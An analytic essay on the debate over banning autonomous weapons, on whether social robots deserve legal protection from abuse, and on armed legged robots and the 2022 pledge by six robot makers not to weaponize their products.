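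Arkin admitted limits that Ackerman did not. He said that ethical autonomous robots would take considerable time and effort, and were not a short-term goal for the wars of the day, which were typically counterinsurgencies. He had in mind their use in wars between states and in narrow situations. This is a large concession, since Sharkey was particularly worried about insurgent warfare. The post also does not discuss arms races or mass use. It draws on an article Arkin published in July 2013, two years before the letter.

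Arkin was "not averse" to a ban on autonomous weapons but thought it premature while research might still show that robots protect civilians better. Arkin argued that campaigners "would be better served by a call for a moratorium", but found even that hard to imagine unless such weapons clearly violated the laws of war.

Robotistry calls it "eminently reasonable" to hold off on a ban until we know what we would be giving up, but denies that finding out requires armed robots. Engineers could study perception and ethical behavior in robots that look after children, find lost hikers or break up bar fights. That research would cover a good part of the problem, but not the hardest part, which is judging whether a particular person in a war zone is still fighting. A moratorium that allowed unarmed research on recorded battlefield data might be a sensible compromise.

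### Blaming people and keeping them in control

Ackerman repeatedly argued that blaming technology for human decisions is "at best counterproductive and at worst nonsensical". In his view, any technology can be used for evil, and some technologies developed for killing later did great good. He would gladly have signed a letter about the decision to use the weapons.

Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics and technology group at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that sometimes "you can't separate the technology from its use". He gave the example of nuclear weapons, which he considers inherently indiscriminate, with no morally defensible use. He said autonomous weapons might be like this too, but that the question needed more investigation. Lin sympathized with a ban but, like Ackerman, found it hard to see how one could happen, because "it's a short hop from innocent research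 to weaponization".

Lin's example shows that Ackerman's principle can't be right as a general rule. The principle would count equally against the treaties on nerve gas, which is also harmless until a person decides to use it. States ban some weapons because the decision to use them is too easy to make badly and too hard to undo. Whether autonomous weapons belong in that group depends on facts about arms races and mass use, which can't be deduced from the principle.

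George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article and had signed the letter, thought Ackerman had missed the letter's key words. The letter proposed banning offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", while Ackerman had considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming, with humans effectively still in the loop. Dvorsky feared a later stage, in which AI systems smarter than people fight each other in ways too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

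Dvorsky was right that Ackerman did not engage with the phrase "beyond meaningful human control." But Ackerman's robot works through the rules of engagement by itself and then fires, which looks a lot like what the signatories wanted to ban. It is hard to say whether the robot is beyond meaningful human control, because the letter does not define the term. Robotistry complains that engineers have no measure of how much human control "autonomous" implies, so nobody could determine whether a given robot was beyond "meaningful" control. A treaty would need something inspectors could check, such as a record showing that a named person approved each target.

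### Two later exchanges on the blog

In 2016 Mark Gubrud, a physicist who taught peace and war studies at the University of North Carolina, proposed a check of roughly that kind. His guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, mentioned an idea he and the physicist Jürgen Altmann had for using cryptographic proof that an accountable human was in control.

Gubrud's main concern was accidental war. He cited the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which he attributed partly to overreliance on complex automated systems under time pressure. He warned that rival networks of autonomous weapons, designed in secret by hostile teams, could interact in ways that neither side expected and start fighting before anyone had resolved a false alarm. He wrote that in several Cold War crises one or a few people had chosen not to escalate, whereas "machines simply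 execute their programs". Ackerman had used nearly the same premise about machines to reassure his readers in 2012.

Gubrud called it "endlessly debatable" whether autonomous weapons would kill more or fewer people if nothing else changed, but he argued that other things would change. Without mentioning Ackerman, he also corrected the common misreading of the Pentagon's 2012 directive. His example was an anti-ship missile that picks out enemy ships over a wide area by itself. The Pentagon classed it as only "semi-autonomous" and so exempted it from senior review.

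The other exchange was about *Slaughterbots*, a short film, made by supporters of a ban, in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon directive, criticized it on the blog. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, or that people would be defenseless against them. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered him point by point, and Scharre thanked them for their reply in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). This dispute tested the letter's argument more directly than Ackerman's had. If nets and jammers stop most small drones, they could spread as widely as Kalashnikovs without becoming a means of mass killing.

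### Treaty talks and battlefields in late 2026

Walsh had hoped that the letter would "spur the UN to get a ban in place". The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. In 2021, the United States called for a "non-binding code of conduct" instead of a treaty (Russell, 2022).

The convention's 128 member states met again in November 2026. Beforehand, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026). By the midpoint of the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC,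 2026) to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", the disputed phrase from the letter 11 years earlier.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks ran over on their last scheduled day, with Russia among the states stalling and negotiators considering a non-binding deal. The talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the outcome as only a minimal consensus.

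Meanwhile, armies have gone ahead with autonomous weapons. *Warfare* (2026) treats automated weapons as an established part of the battlefield and favors limits on their use over a preemptive ban, partly because some states still reject a ban. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the number of autonomous weapons systems keeps rising.

The signatories were right that deployment was years, not decades, away, and they seem to have been right about an arms race. Gubrud reported that as early as 2013 a Russian deputy prime minister had pointed to American developments when he called for weapons that "strike on their own". The race also makes a ban harder to achieve. Even *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), which is critical of these weapons, concedes that building fully autonomous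 ones as a deterrent could become necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and pulled far enough ahead. The weapons' spread among national armies does not confirm the letter's separate prediction about terrorists and warlords.

Ackerman was right that autonomous weapons would exist, and Arkin was right that even a moratorium was hard to imagine. Ackerman had also argued that a ban would fail because of cheap parts and delivery drones, but states never adopted one. Governments, including two of the largest arms producers, opposed it. His other prediction, that robots would soon identify enemy combatants at least as well as soldiers, is much harder to check. That would require counts of civilian deaths per attack for robots and for soldiers in similar fighting, as well as the number of attacks that happened only because robots were available. Armies at war rarely publish any of these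 figures.

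## Legal protection for social robots and the duties of roboticists

In September 2012, Automaton published *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a guest post by Kate Darling, an intellectual-property researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Darling (2012) argued that society may one day want laws against abusing social robots, which engineers design to engage people through cues such as expressions, sounds and gestures. Her argument was about the people who live with these robots and treat them as if they had feelings. She did not think that robots could suffer, or that they would soon be as complex as animals.

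### Why people might protect a robot

Darling began with how readily people project feelings onto a machine that moves by itself. The US military once tested a six-legged robot that cleared land mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg each time and dragged itself along on the rest, until the colonel in charge called the test "inhumane" and stopped it. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, took it out of the room while they changed clothes and felt guilty about putting it back in its box, though they knew it was a robot.

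Engineers can strengthen this tendency on purpose. Darling cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who distinguishes social robots from dolls. A child decides when to pretend that a doll is alive, but may have less choice about engaging with a robot that demands attention.

Darling then argued that animal protection laws often follow human attachment more than biology. Many Americans oppose killing horses for meat but eat cows, though no biological difference justifies this. Few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. If people protect the animals they relate to, they may also come to protect social robots "regardless of their capacities".

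That is a prediction about what people will demand, and they could demand it for bad reasons. In the paper's original abstract, quoted in *Silicon Rights* (2012), Darling called the analysis descriptive but hoped it would provide a basis for normative discussion. Her main argument for such laws comes from Kant's view that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves. Parents already stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet, partly because it was expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat. Adults also react to seeing robots mistreated. After the robot dinosaur Pleo went on sale in 2007, people posted videos of themselves "torturing" it, and some viewers laughed while others accused them of horrible cruelty. Darling later organized her own Pleo torture session at a conference, according to Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013).

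Darling conceded that a law protecting social robots would be hard to write. Her trial definition covers an embodied object with some autonomous behavior that is "specifically designed to socially interact with humans". This excludes a mine-clearing robot, which isn't designed to be sociable, and a definition loose enough to include one might also include a vacuum cleaner. Lawmakers would also have to define mistreatment. Engineers at Boston Dynamics kicked their four-legged robot Spot to show that it could keep its balance, and MIT Media Lab describes viewers who were horrified by what looked like animal cruelty. A law based on those viewers' reactions could have banned a useful test. Darling also expected that protecting robots would cost money to enforce, limit what owners may do with their property, and possibly reduce investment in research.

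### Robovie in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues investigated whether children's feelings about a robot lead to moral judgments in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. They recruited 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that talked about coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and led it to a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of being in the closet. Each child then had a 50-minute interview.

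The percentages of children who gave each answer were:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |

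For comparison, 98% of the children objected to putting a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning. A child had to object to the closet, say it would be wrong even in a country where people routinely put robots in closets, and give a reason such as fairness or harm. By that test, 31% reasoned morally about Robovie and 74% about a person.

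These answers fit Darling's comparison with animal law quite well. Most of the children thought people could wrong Robovie, but very few said it could not be owned. The law treats dogs in roughly the same way. The children's views were not entirely consistent, though. Only 11% said a person could not sell Robovie, yet 63% objected when the interviewer described aliens selling robots like it.

The Robovie study is weaker support for Darling's claim that people project feelings onto robots even when they know better, because the children did not know better. A hidden operator controlled Robovie, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was controlling it. A child who objects to locking up a robot because he believes it is frightened is reasoning sensibly from a false belief. Older children also had lower scores, so it is unclear how much of the effect lasts into adulthood.

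Evidence about owners is more mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of more than 3,000 postings in online AIBO forums, in which 60% credited the robot dog with mental states but only 12% gave it moral standing. Nobody had asked these people about morality, so 12% may be too low. Still, many people can evidently be fond of a robot without thinking they have moral duties to it.

Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes a more direct test, in which Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University gave people a choice between a boring task and shaking a robot. Most people willingly shook a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. Some may just have disliked the noise, but in a related experiment people were more likely to feel guilty when the robot reacted as if it were upset. In *The morality of abusing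 a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 videos of abuse and found no significant difference between their moral judgments of abusing a robot and abusing a human. This suggests that many people disapprove of abusing robots, though it doesn't prove that they judge it the same way as abusing humans.

### Whether cruelty to robots carries over

The Kantian argument works only if mistreating robots makes people treat living things worse. Sharkey has taken this possibility seriously, although he thinks robots are mere devices. robotmonkeys' *People for the Ethical Treatment of Robots* quotes him telling CNN that kicking a robot is unethical only "if the robot could feel pain", but warning that people who get used to it may become more likely to abuse things that do feel pain.

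Darling returned to the subject in the IEEE Spectrum blog post *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. Japanese researchers had sent a remotely operated Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka, where groups of unsupervised children blocked its way, called it an idiot, and punched and kicked it. When the researchers interviewed children who had done this, 74% described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like. Half believed their behavior was "stressful or painful" for it.

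These children saw the robot as lifelike but did not become protective of it, which suggests that projection alone does not lead to protection. It also makes the Kantian worry more serious, because a child who thinks a kick hurts and kicks anyway is practicing something close to cruelty, unlike an engineer who kicks Spot to test its balance. The interviews could not establish whether kicking the robot changed how the children later treated pets or playmates. Even if the same children were later rough with animals, they might have been rough to begin with.

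A proper test would randomly assign children to robots that respond differently to hitting, then observe the children later with animals or other children. South Korean researchers did something similar to the first part with Shelly, a robot tortoise that pulls in its head and legs for 14 seconds when a child hits it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, this significantly reduced the abuse. Hiding for 7 seconds increased it because children enjoyed making the tortoise hide, and when it hid for 28 seconds they got bored and left. Jason Choi, one of the developers, believed the children had also learned not to abuse other robots, but he acknowledged that his team "didn't specifically verify that", and it is even less certain that the lesson would extend to animals.

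Shelly also shows that designers can reduce abuse without a law, as does a Yale experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* A researcher posing as a participant insulted, shook and threw a small robot called Cozmo. Real participants were more likely to step in when two other Cozmos turned toward the victim and looked sad. Yet these participants did not report more empathy for the victim or rate its treatment as more abusive. The Yale team's possible explanations include unconscious empathy and group pressure. If group pressure is the main cause, people may defend robots largely because they think others expect it, and public support for a law would be a poor measure of how much they care about robots.

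### Suffering and public morality

A more basic objection is that the law should protect whatever can suffer, so robots that feel nothing have no claim to protection. Darling anticipated this, noting that one might oppose basing laws on sentiment instead of "morally consistent criteria". Her animal examples do not really answer the objection, because although sentiment may explain why Americans protect horses and not cows, both animals feel pain. If the difference in treatment is arbitrary, that is a reason to treat cows better, but it does not justify protecting a machine.

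Basing protection on sentiment would also let manufacturers influence what the law protects. Wieringa's experiments suggest that a small speaker and a crying sound can do much to evoke sympathy. A company could add them to a security robot to discourage people from interfering with it, and some interference is a form of protest. Popular Science reports that San Francisco residents knocked over a Knightscope patrol robot that an animal shelter had deployed to monitor homeless people. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) suggests that, as companies and governments use robots to spy on and police people, occasional hostility to them may even be a sign of a healthy democracy.

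The legal scholar Mamak proposes a narrower rule that would ban public violence against robots as an offense against public morality, much as some places ban drinking alcohol in public. The ban would be for the sake of humans, so it would not require pretending that robots suffer. People could still do what they like with their own robots at home.

This is a better basis for a law than Darling's analogy with animal abuse, but the law might add little, because someone who smashes another person's robot is already liable for property damage. It would matter mainly when owners attack their own robots in public, and it would need an exemption for engineers testing robots outdoors. Until someone shows that violence against robots leads to violence against living things, discouraging it through design, as Shelly's makers did, seems more sensible.

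### Rifles on legged robots

In October 2021, Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, exhibited a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army. SWORD Defense Systems made the rifle, which had an effective range of 1,200 meters according to New Scientist's *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle*. Ghost told The War Zone that an operator fully controlled the weapon. The ban that many AI researchers had supported in 2015 would therefore not have covered it.

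The robot was a general-purpose machine, useful for patrols, inspection and bomb disposal. In *Ghost Robotics’ Minitaur Demonstrates Impressive New Skills*, Ackerman (2017) had described an earlier Ghost robot climbing, jumping and walking on ice. The same agility lets a legged robot carry a gun over ground that would stop a wheeled or tracked vehicle.

Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, whom *Spectrum* also interviewed about armed robots, defended the idea in Neumann's *Give a dog a gun*. He argued that the legs were the only difference between this robot and other uncrewed systems that can carry weapons, and that people would get used to it as they had to Predator drones. He expected official approval to take years and special forces to be the main users. Ghost Robotics' web page *Robots in the Real World* emphasizes the "demonstrated ability to transfer risk from humans to robots".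 This benefits the soldier who stays behind cover, but it helps the people in front of the rifle only if the operator uses the extra safety to wait and look again.

Parikh was right that armies would take an interest. Roaten (2023) reported in August that the US Army was exploring how to mount an infantry rifle on Ghost's robot, and Janes later reported that US Special Operations Command was considering grenade launchers and shotguns for robots. Ghost's marketing also became bolder. Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding* describes a company video in which the robot quickly kills two armed combatants. Even so, Roaten reported in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV* that the US military still had no formal requirement for legged robots when Ghost launched the arm.

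### What six companies promised

Other manufacturers wanted to distance themselves from this. On October 6, 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published a pledge, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, hosted by ANYbotics. They promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. The pledge covers remotely operated robots as well as autonomous ones, so it would apply to a robot like Ghost's, which the 2015 proposal did not cover because it had a human operator.

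The signatories limited the promise in several ways:

- They would review customers' intended uses only "when possible".
- They would "explore" technical features that reduce the risk, with no commitment to install any.
- They took no issue with "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

The signatories also called on policymakers to prohibit misuse. Robert Playter, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that the company was concerned about individuals making "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots. He also said that the public had to trust the technology before it would be broadly accepted. The signatories thus had a commercial reason for restraint, since videos of robots firing guns hurt companies that hope to sell robots for homes and factories. This motive doesn't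 make the pledge insincere, and it may make it more reliable, at least while civilian customers matter more to the companies than armies do.

The pledge concerns weapons, not military work in general. Spot had already taken part in a French army reconnaissance exercise, and the pledge does not clearly rule out using robots to find targets for others to shoot. Neumann points out that a robot used this way can be just as lethal as an armed one.

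### Whether the signatories have kept the pledge

It is hard to tell whether the signatories have kept their pledge, because they did not promise to publish the sales they refuse or let anyone inspect their records. In the best-known case, a July 2022 video showed a four-legged Unitree robot firing a gun, which a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted, according to Military Times (2022). The video shows how little control a manufacturer has over a robot after selling it, but it is not evidence of a broken pledge, because Unitree signed three months later.

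Roboticists raised other doubts in *MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot*, an online discussion that Tobias started about an art collective's stunt. One participant alleged that Clearpath's vehicles served as test machines for the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program, and that Open Robotics was a partner in a military version of its robot software. Another said that buyers of Clearpath's Husky robot do not sign anything ruling out military use. These are unverified forum posts, and army research would not by itself break the pledge. Helping to develop an armed vehicle might break it, depending on whether the vehicle counts as an "advanced-mobility general-purpose" robot, a term the signatories did not define. Open Robotics has a further difficulty because anyone can download its open-source software without telling the company what it is for.

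Technical safeguards would help only up to a point. Tobias argued that autonomous vehicles need systems that prevent misuse, since a robot that cannot detect when someone is using it as a weapon will invite such use. But a robot can weigh its load much more easily than it can determine what the load is for, and a camera may weigh as much as a gun. A manufacturer can more realistically vet large orders, withhold repairs and software updates from customers who arm its robots, and include these conditions in the sales contract.

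These measures put part of the responsibility on the manufacturer, whereas Ackerman had attributed the danger to whoever programs the robot. The manufacturer of a general-purpose robot may never meet the person who adds the gun. Even Arkin's responsibility advisor, which makes an operator accept responsibility before a mission, is used long after the sale. But since 2021 no manufacturer of legged robots can call such a use unforeseeable, and only the manufacturer can refuse the sale.

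A company might answer that elected governments should decide which weapons are acceptable, and this argument has some merit when the customer is an army. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told 34th Street (2026) that federal law and treaty obligations determine the Pentagon's rules for using force. But those rules do not bind a private buyer, and a government's permission to arm robots does not oblige any company to supply them. SWORD itself restricts who can buy its armed robot. Its president told Fortune (2023) that the robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" from reaching the police, if it ever did.

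An army that wants armed robots can still get them if a few companies refuse to make them. China South Industries Group, which did not sign the pledge, demonstrated armed "robot wolves" at an air show in November 2024. American lawmakers have not done much of what the signatories asked either. Duncan reports in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest limits on autonomous weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. Duncan also reports that a handful of engineers have resigned over military uses of AI, including a leading robotics expert at OpenAI.
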